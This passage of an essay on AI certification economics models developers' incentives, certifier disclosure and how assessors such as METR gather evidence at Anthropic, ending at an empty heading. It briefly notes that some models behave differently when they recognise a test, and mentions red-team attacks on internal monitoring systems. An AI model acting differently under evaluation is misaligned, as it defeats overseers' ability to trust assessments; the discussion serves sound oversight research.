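The first term is the increase in the chance of passing, multiplied by the difference between passing and failing. The second is the expected penalty for holding an undeserved certificate.

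Suppose, using invented figures, that *s* = 0.9 and, in millions of dollars, *R* = 50, *L* = 20 and *c* = 40. If the assessor is strict (*f* = 0.1) and there is no later penalty, the left side is 0.8 × 70 = 56, which is more than 40, so the developer does the work. If the assessor is lax (*f* = 0.7), the left side is only 0.2 × 70 = 14, and the developer skips it. Now suppose the assessor is still lax, but later checks expose 20% of undeserved certificates, with a penalty of 200. The checks add 0.7 × 0.2 × 200 = 28, which brings the total to 42, just enough for the developer to do the work.

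Later checks help most when the assessor is lax, because they can expose a careless developer's certificate only if the developer passed in the first place. With the strict assessor, the same checks would add only 4.

Large penalties are a poor substitute for detection. Only the product of *d* and *D* matters in the formula, so a 2% chance of losing $2 billion should deter a developer as much as a 20% chance of losing $200 million, but a start-up worth $100 million can't lose $2 billion. Detection is hardest for Potemkin attributes such as the thoroughness of past testing, for which *d* may be close to zero unless the scheme arranges later inspections or an employee speaks up.

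Without later checks, *s* and *f* matter equally. Wrongly failing 10% more of the careful developers reduces the incentive by 7, and so does wrongly passing 10% more of the careless ones. The standard economic theory of crime makes the same prediction about convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) tested this prediction in two experiments where participants could steal from one another and the chance of a mistaken verdict varied. Both kinds of error weakened deterrence, but punishing the innocent weakened it more, as they had predicted for people who dislike risk or losses. Companies may be less sensitive to this than individuals. Still, an assessor that fails careful developers at random may weaken the incentive more than the formula implies.

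A lax assessor also tends to reduce *R*, since hospitals will pay less for a certificate that proves less. But sellers can sometimes profit from an inaccurate test. *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers* (2025) analyzes two competing sellers. In theory, accurate certification is more profitable for them if buyers are risk-neutral, but noisy certification can be more profitable if buyers are especially averse to losses. In the experiment, sellers earned more under noisy certification at most of the fees and accuracy levels tested, partly because it reduced competition between them. If AI markets work like this, developers might lobby for a weaker test, which would give them less reason to do the work.

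### When joining pays

A developer can also stay out of a voluntary scheme. If staying out brings neither gain nor loss, a developer that would do the work joins only if

$$sR - (1-s)L - c - \text{fee} \ge 0$$

With the figures above, this is $3 million (45 − 2 − 40) minus the fee. So the strict scheme gives the developer a strong incentive once it has joined, but a fee above $3 million would keep it from joining.

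Cihon and colleagues recommend, among other things, making failure costly. Raising *L* from 20 to 60 strengthens the incentive inside the strict scheme from 56 to 88. But joining is then worth 45 − 6 − 40 = −1 even before the fee, so the developer stays out and the stronger incentive has no effect on it.

| Scheme (millions of dollars, before any fee) | Incentive to do the work (at least 40 needed) | Profit from joining and doing the work | Profit from joining and skipping the work |
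|---|---|---|---|
| Strict assessor | 56 | 3 | −13 |
| Lax assessor | 14 | 3 | 29 |
| Lax assessor with later checks | 42 | 3 | 1 |
| Strict assessor, *L* = 60 | 88 | −1 | −49 |
| Lax assessor, *L* = 60 | 22 | −1 | 17 |

The last row is the worst combination. Punishing failure more severely doesn't fix a lax scheme, because careless developers rarely fail a lax test. They would still make 17 by joining, while a developer that did the work would lose money.

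Some developers would do the tests anyway, so for them *c* is not a cost of joining. Joining is worth 43 to such a developer, and still 39 when *L* is 60. A strict voluntary scheme that punishes failure harshly may therefore attract developers that were already careful and lose those that would have started testing in order to pass. Its certificates would be accurate, and hospitals could rely on them, but they would not improve the developers that earn them, just as the diplomas in Spence's example do not improve the graduates.

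Under a mandatory scheme, a developer that stays out has to give up the market. Suppose it earns $100 million from hospitals. Passing is then worth 100 instead of 50, so joining and doing the work brings 90 − 6 − 40 = 44, even with *L* at 60. A regulator can therefore attach a much larger loss to failure than a voluntary scheme can. But a developer that earns only $50 million from hospitals would again end up at −1 and will leave. Tsoy similarly finds that a minimum safety level never lowers investment in the model, but an overly strict one can drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, so a legal requirement with a lax assessor would achieve less.

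The evidence that Cihon and colleagues cite is consistent with this. Mandatory schemes have higher compliance, though voluntary ones are sometimes more cost-effective. Voluntary schemes can also fail to attract applicants. Malta launched a certificate for AI systems in summer 2020 and expected government buyers, businesses and consumers to create demand for it. By May 2021, no developer had applied. The scheme was less than a year old, but developers may also have reasonably doubted that *R* would cover the cost.

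Brundage and colleagues warn that responsible developers could be at a disadvantage if they pay for audits and their rivals don't, while the public remains exposed to the weakest companies. As a compromise, *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), from the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), suggests combining binding rules for safety and robustness with voluntary certificates for qualities such as fairness. Voluntary certificates could also reward developers that go beyond the legal minimum.

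### What passing is worth

Nobody seems to have published a dollar estimate of *R* for a frontier developer. The evidence on its possible sources is mostly indirect, and much of it consists of proposals.

Consumers may do little to reward certification. In the inheritance experiment, they entrusted hardly any more money to a certified automated adviser than to an uncertified one. Businesses have more at stake and may be choosier. The World Economic Forum's *This underestimated tool could make AI innovation safer* suggests that companies might buy only certified hiring systems, to be sure that someone keeps monitoring them for bias.

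Older industries show that *R* can be large enough. Brundage and colleagues report that the mark of Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing organization, appears on 22 billion products a year. They add that companies will pay for certification if people avoid products without it, and that full participation in product testing has often required regulation.

Procurement rules can raise *R* abruptly, because a bidder without the required certificate loses the entire contract. The World Economic Forum wants governments to lead by example, and Brundage and colleagues recommend requiring audits for government purchases, especially in health and defence. Such rules wouldn't affect a developer that doesn't sell to governments. Brundage and colleagues mention Safe Superintelligence, which doesn't prioritize selling to businesses or even releasing its systems. For a company like that, the *R*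 from customers is roughly zero, so a voluntary certificate would have to offer some other benefit.

Insurance could reward developers for passing an audit. An insurer that can see which developers passed can offer better terms to them and to businesses that build on their models. The AI Underwriting Company, which employs two of the paper's authors, has proposed an underwriting standard along these lines. But some insurers have begun to exclude AI-related harms from their policies, so discounted cover may not be available. The savings may also be modest. A 10% discount adds $5 million to *R* only if the developer pays $50 million in premiums. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work best for operational risks from using AI systems, such as a medical model's mistakes, and less well for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

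They also report growing interest among investors in AI-related risks and argue that audits would make it easier to invest with confidence, though they do not estimate how much cheaper capital would become. Their argument is plausible, particularly if lenders or shareholders fear an expensive accident. But they doubt that market discipline alone will be enough in an industry where profits may be years away.

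Assessment can also benefit developers directly, whatever outsiders think, by finding faults they can fix. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. An assessor who finds a dangerous fault early may save the company from a costly incident. A developer that values finding faults early will want a strict assessor, not the lax one it would prefer if it wanted only the logo.

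The developer's size also matters. A model with few buyers costs almost as much to test as one with many, but the gain from extra sales is much smaller. A start-up for which *R* is 5 instead of 50 can't justify spending 40 on the tests, however honest its founders are. This may help explain why firms with higher revenues adopt certification more substantively in some of the studies that Cihon and colleagues cite. They attribute the difference to resources.

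### What failure and exposure cost

A failed assessment does a developer little harm if nobody hears about it or customers don't care. Cihon and colleagues therefore suggest that a scheme may have to promote its certificate, so that customers know to penalize developers that fail.

The case of Pieces Technologies is discouraging for *D*, because the company settled with Texas without paying anything. It may have lost business from the publicity, but a rival deciding whether to check its own figures would have seen no fine. Some laws now set larger penalties for false statements about safety.

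Reputation could matter more than fines. The *International AI Safety Report* suggests that damage to users' trust might, over the long term, give developers a stronger reason to invest in safety than short-term competition implies. But a careless company may bear only part of the damage it causes. In 2008 a Chinese producer sold baby formula contaminated with melamine, and thousands of babies went to hospital. Brundage and colleagues write that people distrusted Chinese milk products for at least a decade, which hurt companies that had done nothing wrong. They also cite the Three Mile Island nuclear accident as an example of how a single incident can set back an entire industry. Since *D* includes only what the careless developer loses, it can be far smaller than the total harm. Careful developers have a selfish reason to want their rivals audited, because a rival's failure can hurt them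 too.

Employees are probably the best hope for raising *d*. The engineers who were supposed to run the tests know whether they ran them, even when no outsider could find out. Brundage and colleagues favour protecting whistleblowers and suggest paying bounties to people who reveal that a company misled its auditor. Suppose an undeserved certificate has a 5% chance of being exposed by outside inspection alone, and whistleblower protection raises the chance of exposure to 20%. With the lax assessor and a penalty of 200, the incentive to do the work rises from 21 to 42, so the developer now does it. Staff might also prefer to work for a certified company, which would add to *R*, though this is speculative.

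### Outside rewards and inner commitment

So far we have assumed that the developer cares only about money. But many people who build AI systems care about safety for its own sake, and one objection to certification is that rewards and penalties may weaken this motive, an effect economists call *crowding out*. For example, an engineer might start to focus on what the assessor will check instead of what could hurt a patient.

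To add commitment to the earlier illustration, let *v* be the amount a developer would sacrifice to do the work out of commitment alone. The developer does the work if *v* plus the incentive from the scheme is at least 40. If *v* is 45, it does the work without a scheme. Suppose that joining the scheme with the lax assessor and no later checks provides an incentive of 14 but lowers *v* to 20. The total is then 34, so the developer stops doing the work, and the scheme has made patients less safe. With the strict assessor, the incentive is 56, which is enough even if *v* falls to zero.

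Even a strict assessor can't make up for lost commitment to work that the criteria leave out. If the criteria don't mention children, for example, the scheme doesn't reward testing the model on childhood disorders, and the developer will do those tests only if somebody there cares about them.

Cihon and colleagues make a recommendation that addresses crowding out, although they don't use the term. They recommend that schemes require applicants to build the values behind the criteria into their organizational identity and strategy, and cite research suggesting that this makes substantive adoption more likely. A developer might let its head of clinical safety veto a release, for example. Outside rewards can also help committed insiders win arguments. A safety team that wants another month of testing has a better case against the sales department if the company would lose its certificate by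 skipping the tests.

This seems right, but a company can easily fake commitment by writing values into a strategy document. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that applicants sometimes adopt one part of a scheme sincerely and another only on paper, perhaps because people inside the company disagree about how much the criteria matter. Companies that readily embrace a scheme's values may also have already held them. An assessor would learn more by asking whether the safety team has ever delayed a launch, and what happened to the people who asked for the delay.

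## What silence reveals and how much a certifier discloses

If a developer won't say whether its safety team has ever delayed a launch, a hospital may suspect that the answer is no. In theory, this kind of suspicion can make almost every developer reveal what it knows, even if no law requires it. It can also let a certifier charge a high fee for a certificate that gives hospitals almost no information.

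### Why only the worst should stay silent

Suppose developers are scored on the quality of their safety testing, and scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each developer knows its own score and can prove it for free. Hospitals pay a price equal to a developer's score if they can see it, or to the average score of the developers that don't disclose theirs if they can't.

If only developers above 90 publish at first, the silent ones average 45, so hospitals pay them 45. Every silent developer above 45 would then earn more by publishing. Once they publish, the average among the rest falls to 22.5, so those above 22.5 publish too, and the average falls to 11.25. This continues because the best silent developer is always better than the silent average. In the end, hospitals treat silence as proof of a score of 0.

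Economists call this *unravelling*. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the literature, traces the term to a 1978 article by Viscusi that used a job-market example, and the general result to 1981 articles by Grossman and Milgrom. The averaging is the same as in Akerlof's market for used cars, but these sellers can prove their quality, so the good ones leave the silent group instead of the market. If the argument held in practice, laws requiring disclosure would waste money.

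### Why developers stay silent anyway

Unravelling has plainly not happened in AI, as the low scores in the Foundation Model Transparency Index show. One reason is that proof costs money. Suppose a certificate that reports a developer's exact score costs 10, in the same units as the price. A developer right at the cut-off, *t*, does equally well either way. It earns *t* − 10 with the certificate and *t*/2 without it, because the silent developers' scores run from 0 to *t*:

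$$t - 10 = \frac{t}{2}, \quad \text{so} \quad t = 20$$

A developer with a score of 15 stays silent, because it would end up with 5 if it certified and gets 10 if it doesn't. The cut-off score for applying is always twice the cost of certification, so nobody applies when the cost is 50.

Developers as a group lose money on certification. Each would sell at 50 if there were no certificates. When certificates are available, hospitals still pay 50 on average, but 80% of developers spend 10 on a certificate, so average earnings fall to 42. Smith points out in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* that firms in this position would prefer to commit never to disclose. Dranove and Jin cite a related result by Jovanovic that compulsory disclosure costs society more than it is worth if cost is the only reason firms stay silent.

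Silence can also persist because some developers have nothing to show. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release wouldn't affect their firms' future earnings. In Dye's model, as Smith presents it, some managers have no information and can't prove that they have none. Suppose proof is free again, but 10 out of 160 developers have no test results. Their true scores average 50, like everyone else's. Of the other 150, the 30 with scores below 20 can hide among them, and the 40 silent developers then average

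$$\frac{10 \times 50 + 30 \times 10}{40} = 20$$

Hospitals therefore pay 20 for a silent developer's model, and no developer below 20 wants to publish. Even if only one developer in sixteen has no evidence, the worst fifth of those with evidence stay silent too. If half of all developers had no evidence, the cut-off for publishing would rise to about 41.

This excuse is more believable for some AI developers than for others. A start-up may really have no clinical test results, but a frontier developer can afford to test and usually does. If it leaves out the result of a standard test, hospitals should suspect that the result was bad. A developer can also make the excuse true by not testing. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose the findings. A rule that makes developers publish their test results should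 therefore also specify which tests they must run.

Protecting secrets is a better reason for silence. Dye, in *Proprietary and nonproprietary disclosures*, defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure reduces the present value of a firm's cash flows. A developer that describes a new training method may help its rivals, and one that describes its defences may help thieves. If disclosure costs a developer 30, the cut-off in the first example rises to 60, and outsiders can infer little from silence. The problem is worse if the best developers have the most to hide. Smith describes a model by Wagenhofer in which disclosing good news can provoke an outsider into harming the firm, and firms sometimes disclose only middling results. An independent assessor can reduce the cost of disclosure by examining the secrets and publishing only a conclusion.

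Hospitals that buy AI may also fail to draw the right inference from a developer's silence. Dranove and Jin remark that patients may stubbornly believe their own hospital is above average even if it publishes nothing. Buyers of AI may be just as loyal. Unravelling also requires buyers to agree on what counts as better. According to Wan and colleagues, OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in the 2024 transparency index but disclosed no provider in 2025. A hospital can't conclude anything bad from that omission, because no provider is obviously the worst.

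Two more explanations from the review seem to fit AI. Cigarette makers were all reluctant to disclose long-term harm, even if some brands were less harmful, because the news would have reduced demand for every brand. AI developers might keep quiet about how often their models cause harm for the same reason. A company with a good score may also fear that publishing it will oblige the company to publish a worse one later, which could well happen to a developer that releases several models a year.

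### How a monopoly certifier profits from silence

Lizzeri's *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (1999) studies what a certifier would publish if it had no competitors and wanted only profit. Suppose, in the same example, that the certifier can measure any developer's score at no cost, charges everyone the same fee, and announces in advance what it will publish.

If the certifier publishes exact scores, its fee replaces the cost above, so the cut-off is twice the fee. The certifier earns the most by charging 25. Developers who score above 50 then buy certification, and the certifier earns an average of 12.5 across all developers in the market.

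A certifier can earn more by publishing less. Suppose it reveals only whether a developer scored above 50. Certified developers average 75 and the others average 25, so a certificate is worth 50 to any developer that qualifies. Half of all developers qualify and pay 50, so the certifier earns an average of 25 per developer.

If the certifier lowers the pass mark to 20, the averages become 60 for certified models and 10 for uncertified ones. The difference is still 50, so it can charge the same fee, but now 80% of developers qualify and it earns 40. It earns the most with a pass mark just above 0, when nearly every developer buys a certificate. Hospitals then pay 50 for a certified model, the same as if they knew nothing, and 0 for an uncertified one, because only the very worst developers lack a certificate. The certifier therefore collects the full 50 as its fee.

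Every developer would be better off without the certifier, but if one refuses to pay, outsiders will assume its quality is 0. Lizzeri finds that in a class of markets, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and that it can still capture a large share of the surplus.

This depends on hospitals being suspicious of uncertified models. If no developer bought a certificate and hospitals kept paying 50 for uncertified models, no developer would gain by being the first to pay a fee of 50. Even one that hospitals believed to be a perfect 100 would have 50 left after the fee, the same as without a certificate. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) describes work by Ali and colleagues on a certifier that must plan for the least profitable outcome. In that model, where sellers don't know their own quality, the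 best test is noisy and has a continuous range of scores.

Competition can also undermine the scheme. Suppose a second certifier offers exact scores for 30. A developer with a score of 95 can keep 65 instead of nothing by switching, and every other developer above 30 also gains. Those that stay with the first certifier have an average score of only 15, so its certificate is no longer worth 50. If competition drives the price of an exact score down to 0, the original unravelling argument applies. Lizzeri shows that competition among certifiers can lead to full revelation.

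Competition among certifiers may not lead to full disclosure. According to Dranove and Jin, anything short of perfect competition leaves some information out, and sellers with several certifiers to choose from can shop around for a good rating, especially if they can hide their failed applications. *Intermediaries Revisited* argues that mature certification markets end up with a few providers, protected partly by the cost of switching. Bribery could distort the results further. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that this doesn't apply in Lizzeri's extreme case, because producers have no reason to bribe a certifier that reveals nothing.

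### Revealing what developers know but not finding out more

In Lizzeri's model, better information changes who gets the money but doesn't increase the total. *Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) studies a market where buyers would buy more of a product if they knew it was good, so information creates value. Each seller knows only the probability that its product is good.

In their main example, if a product that is certainly good brings in 100, one that buyers think is 50% likely to be good brings in 25. A certifier like Lizzeri's would sell everyone the same meaningless certificate for 25. It can earn more, 33 on average, by selling meaningless certificates at many different prices. A developer that is 80% sure its model is good buys one for 64, and a developer that is 30% sure buys one for 9. Hospitals see which certificate each developer bought, so they learn how confident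 it is. Nobody gains by lying, because a more expensive certificate raises the developer's revenue by exactly the extra fee.

Hospitals have still learned nothing that the developers didn't already know. Tests that settled whether each model was good would raise average revenue to 50, but the certifier wouldn't profit from running them. A test priced for doubtful developers would also attract confident ones, who are more likely to pass, and the certifier would have to let the confident ones keep some of the gains. So in this example it runs no informative tests, and in general it runs fewer than would be best for society. Celik and Strausz conclude that regulators should focus on getting certifiers to acquire new information. This seems especially important for AI, because developers are often unsure what their models will do.

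### When developers can improve their scores

The developers in these examples couldn't change their scores. If they can choose how much testing to do, a certificate for anything above 0 will lead them all to do the bare minimum, and hospitals will pay almost nothing for it. A certifier that wants to charge a high fee then has to reveal more. Albano and Lizzeri's *A monopolistic market for certification* (1997) finds that a monopoly certifier still gives noisy signals, and that producers supply less quality than they would if buyers knew everything. Their later *Strategic certification and provision of quality* (2001) shows that the certifier can reach its best outcome with anything from full disclosure to partial, noisy disclosure. Dranove and Jin explain that it can disclose everything if the fee varies with the certified quality, or charge a flat fee, blur the grades and earn the same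 profit.

A certifier that cared more about quality than profit could sometimes raise quality more with a pass mark than with exact scores. Suppose a large developer has to spend *q*²/100 to reach a score of *q*. If hospitals see exact scores, its profit is *q* − *q*²/100, which is highest at a score of 50. If they see only whether it reached 80, it can either do nothing and earn nothing, or spend 64 and sell its model for 80, so it aims for 80 and makes a profit of 16. *Optimal Quality Certification* (Zapechelnyuk, 2020) shows that under standard assumptions pass/fail rules and similarly simple systems are optimal when certification has to motivate producers as well as inform buyers.

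But a demanding pass mark can make smaller developers give up. If a start-up's costs are twice as high, reaching 80 would cost it 128, so it does no testing. With exact scores, it would have reached 25. The certifier could add a lower tier at 40, which would be worthwhile for the start-up. But the large developer would make 24 in the lower tier and only 16 in the upper one, so it would drop to 40 too. To keep it in the upper tier, the certifier would have to lower the upper mark from 80 to just under 60. Either way, adding the lower tier gets the start-up to do some testing but leads the large developer to do less.

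### When coarse grades tell the public more

Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2014) prove in *Coarse Grades* that a certifier that wants only to inform the public should never publish exact scores if certification is voluntary and applicants bear a cost.

If certification costs 10 and the certifier publishes exact scores, developers scoring below 20 stay silent. Suppose the certifier instead gives a plain pass to developers between 10 and 20 and publishes exact scores only above that. Developers with a plain pass average 15 and silent ones average 5. The difference of 10 just covers the cost, so developers between 10 and 20 apply. Hospitals still see every exact score they saw before, and they also learn something about developers that would have stayed silent. Harbaugh and Rasmusen call this *honors* grading.

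The table compares three ways of reporting results. The typical error is the square root of the average squared difference between a developer's true score and the hospital's estimate.

| What the certifier publishes | Silent at a cost of 10 | Typical error | Silent at a cost of 40 | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | Below 20 | 2.6 | Below 80 | 20.7 |
| Pass or fail, with a pass mark of 50 | Below 50 | 14.4 | Below 50 | 14.4 |
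| Plain pass, with exact scores at the top | Below 10 | 1.3 | Below 40 | 10.3 |

Pass/fail does badly when certification is cheap. It beats exact scores only at costs above about 31.5, where few developers would pay to publish their exact scores. Honors grading does best at both costs in the table, but pass/fail can be the best of the three if certification is expensive and most developers have low scores.

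Real labels fit the theory fairly well. Harbaugh and Rasmusen looked at 174 voluntary environmental labels in OECD countries and found only 5 that gave exact grades or more than a few levels. All 5 compulsory labels they found gave fine or exact grades. For example, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance met a standard, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label shows how much energy it uses. Five compulsory labels is a small sample, though, and governments may be more likely to require a label when the quality is easy to measure.

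Coarser grades can also bring down a profit-seeking certifier's fee. In Asseyer and Weksler's model, sellers don't know their own quality and may prefer to keep a product if buyers think badly of it. The certifier prefers a precise test with a high fee that only some sellers pay, and sellers with bad results can then pass as untested. A regulator that controls the test but not the fee can get more information to buyers by lumping the low scores together, because the certifier then finds it profitable to sell to every seller. Asseyer and Weksler note that credit ratings have about 20 grades and that only about half of US municipal bonds have one, while the much coarser Energy Star covers 96% of the US dishwasher market. Bonds and dishwashers differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak support for the model.

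### When developers choose the test

Developers choose many of their own tests, and hospitals see only the results that developers publish. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) analyzes a seller that doesn't yet know its quality, picks a test in private, and can hide a bad result by claiming that the test was inconclusive. The paper finds that the seller picks the test that makes buyers think worst of a seller that stays silent.

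Suppose hospitals expect developers to use test A and pay 30 for a silent developer's model. If developers used test B instead, a silent developer's model would be worth only 20. A developer that secretly switches to B can publish a good result, or stay silent after a bad one and still get 30. Every developer would therefore switch, and hospitals would come to expect B.

This usefully leads developers to prefer accurate and reliable tests. But a developer gains nothing from a test that distinguishes among results it would publish anyway. If a pass/fail test is cheaper or more likely to give a clear result, developers will use it and set the pass mark too low. Suppose again that one developer in sixteen has nothing to show. Silence is then worth 20, so the pass mark is also 20. A developer with a score of 25 passes, and hospitals pay it 60, the average for everyone who passed, although it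 is much more like the silent developers. Hospitals' estimates would be most accurate with a pass mark of about 53. A regulator could impose that minimum. If tests are costly, raising the standard somewhat can also save money because fewer developers take them.

According to DeMarzo and colleagues, a monopoly certifier would set a higher pass mark than sellers would choose. Its fee deters some sellers from seeking certification, so a missing certificate is weaker evidence of poor quality. Lizzeri's minimal standard depends on buyers having no such alternative explanation for a missing certificate.

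### A pass mark, tiers or a full report

A voluntary AI certification scheme probably needs to offer a pass without a published score, because developers with mediocre scores won't pay to publish them. It can still publish details about the best developers. A compulsory scheme doesn't have to attract applicants, so it can publish full results except for genuine secrets.

Tiers make sense if hospitals already expect more of some developers than of others. Harbaugh and Rasmusen give the example of LEED, a four-level environmental certificate for buildings. A firm with a good reputation may not think a silver rating worth the cost, while a firm with a bad reputation may be glad to get it. A leading AI company might ignore a basic certificate that would help a start-up win its first hospital contract. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, which are tiers for audits rather than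 certificates.

Ease of understanding is another reason to favour a simple pass, though a weaker one than it seems. When the US Federal Trade Commission considered replacing the exact energy costs on the EnergyGuide label with stars, it found that consumers learned most from the exact costs. However, a hospital without AI specialists may find a table of evaluation scores much harder to use than a cost in dollars.

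A certifier also has to decide whether to publish failures. This makes no difference in Harbaugh and Rasmusen's model, because developers know their scores and those that would fail never apply. Real developers are less certain. Harbaugh and Rasmusen credit Farhi, Lerner and Tirole's *Fear of Rejection?* with showing that disclosing failed applications can matter when firms are unsure of their own quality. Publishing failures would stop developers from secretly trying one certifier after another, but it might deter good developers that weren't sure of passing.

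### A market with a handful of developers

Most of these economic models assume that buyers know how quality varies across the market but nothing about any particular seller. A hospital that wants a frontier model can choose from only a few suppliers and knows them by name. If one of them has no certificate, the hospital will judge it partly by its record. This makes Lizzeri's certifier much less powerful. If the hospital would pay 40 for an uncertified model from a famous developer, a certificate that raises the price to 50 is worth only 10 to that developer. A few large developers could also agree not to pay the certifier, which would be hard for hundreds of small ones to arrange.

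Rivals in a small market also react to what the others publish. Dranove and Jin report Board's finding that two competitors may not disclose their quality even if disclosure is free, because disclosure can intensify price competition. Suppose two developers would score 80 and 78. While the scores are secret, each may persuade some hospitals that its model is special. Once hospitals can see that the two are nearly interchangeable, they can use one developer's offer to bargain down the other's price. Dranove and Jin also cite Guo and Zhao, who find that when one of two competitors discloses first, it reveals less than it would if both disclosed at once. An AI scheme might therefore get developers to disclose more by having them all report on the same day.

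A single scale from 0 to 100 is also unrealistic, because one hospital may care most about privacy and another about rare diseases. Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, show that when products have several attributes and buyers want different things, both good and bad firms may stay silent even if disclosure is free. Harbaugh and Rasmusen add that their model doesn't suit cases where one fault is enough to fail a product, such as a hazardous chemical. AI safety is often like this. A medical model that gives excellent advice on average but occasionally recommends a fatal dose should fail, but neither an exact average score nor a coarse grade based on one would reveal the fault.

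## How an assessor gathers evidence inside a developer

To find a rare but dangerous fault, an assessor needs access to the developer's models, records and staff. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, had such access at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It was assessing how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and development (R&D). A certifier's assessor would have to go through much the same steps as METR, although the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is not a certificate.

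### Agreeing the scope

The assessor and the developer first agree on a question, the parts of the company it covers, and who may publish what. According to Brundage and colleagues, they usually do this in one-off contracts that the public rarely sees, and the developer can substantially influence the work's timing, scope and publication.

A badly chosen scope can make an accurate finding misleading. Brundage and colleagues call this an *abstraction error*, in which someone examines one part of a company and draws a conclusion about the whole. Suppose a hospital reads a favourable audit of a medical model. The auditor may have examined only the main product, while the developer runs a version with weaker safeguards for one large customer. The developer may have relaxed a filter or given the model a new tool since the audit. A model that answers safely in a chat may do harm as part of an agent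 that carries out long chains of actions. Thieves may be able to reach the servers that store the model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces and that a thief could use to run a copy, even if the public service is well defended.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's models, computing hardware and governance together. METR was already asking about the company as a whole, because it could not tell from any single model how fast the research was going.

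### Getting access

An assessor with *black-box* access to a model can send it prompts and read the answers, much as a customer does. *Grey-box* access adds a partial view of the internals, and *white-box* access gives access to everything, including the weights. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had only black-box access, according to Brundage and colleagues.

A developer can make black-box access more useful by supplying several versions of the model, switching off its safety filters, or revealing its *chain of thought*, the text a model writes while working on a problem. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

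For the November assessment, METR studied Anthropic's data instead. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of what it received (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). The list includes measurements from the main stages of training, the computing power used for each, test scores for internal models, forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

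A developer keeps some control even when it grants generous access. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR more access than METR expected but could decline individual requests. METR did not ask for or receive permission to try the unreleased models itself. An assessor should publish a list of the requests the developer refused, because readers otherwise can't tell what the assessor found to be sound from what it never saw.

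In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In the same article, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, cautions that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

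Developers have good reason to worry about leaks, since an assessor that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its own systems. In March, someone stole a key to its account for public models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

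### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | What an assessor can learn from it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | What the company claims it did, and who was responsible | Staff may write them to impress the assessor or leave out what went wrong |
| Staff interviews | How people make decisions in practice | People may misremember, not know, or fear for their jobs |
| Logs and computing records | What ran on the company's machines, and when | The company may leave some machines or systems out |
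| Access to the model | How the model behaves in the situations the assessor tries | Customers may have a different version, or the assessor may fail to bring out an ability |
| The assessor's own tests | Whether a result holds up when someone else does the work | The tests may be too few, too easy or unlike real use |

METR's earlier work at Anthropic provides an example of a weak document. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued, based partly on a survey of its staff, that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating R&D. METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also found that Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a "no", an error readers couldn't have detected from the summary alone.

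A company can also be wrong about its own systems. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous content, had an eleven-month gap it had failed to notice earlier. An assessor who had relied on the company's description of its safeguards during those months would have repeated the mistake.

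An assessor's own tests can uncover problems that nobody at the company knows about and that company documents therefore can't list. METR's *Updates* lists a three-week exercise in March 2026 in which a METR employee attacked some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had done the same at OpenAI, also successfully.

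### Why evidence the assessor collects counts for more

Careless developers can produce tidy paperwork almost as easily as careful ones. Suppose 40% of developers are careful, and that 95% of careful developers and 80% of careless ones can supply orderly test records. Seeing such records should raise an assessor's estimate of the chance that a developer is careful from 40% to only 44%. If the assessor instead reruns some of the tests, and 90% of careful developers but only 20% of careless ones pass this check, a pass should raise the estimate from 40% to 75%.

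It also matters who chooses the tests to rerun. If a developer has misreported a tenth of its results, and the assessor reruns *n* of them chosen at random, the chance of hitting at least one misreported result is about

$$1 - 0.9^n$$

If 10% of a developer's reported test results are false and an assessor picks tests to rerun at random, the chance of picking at least one with a false result is about 65% for 10 tests and 96% for 30. If the developer picks the tests instead, it can keep that chance at zero until it runs out of tests with accurate results. Rerunning a test doesn't always expose a false result, though, because an AI model may answer differently each time and a small discrepancy could be due to chance.

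Randomly sampling tests from a developer's list can't detect tests that the developer left off it. Computing records can help, because testing a large model takes a lot of computing time. If the machines were busy for a week and no test on the list explains it, the assessor can ask why. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, so good results in an assessor's tests don't guarantee good behaviour in normal use.

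### What METR concluded

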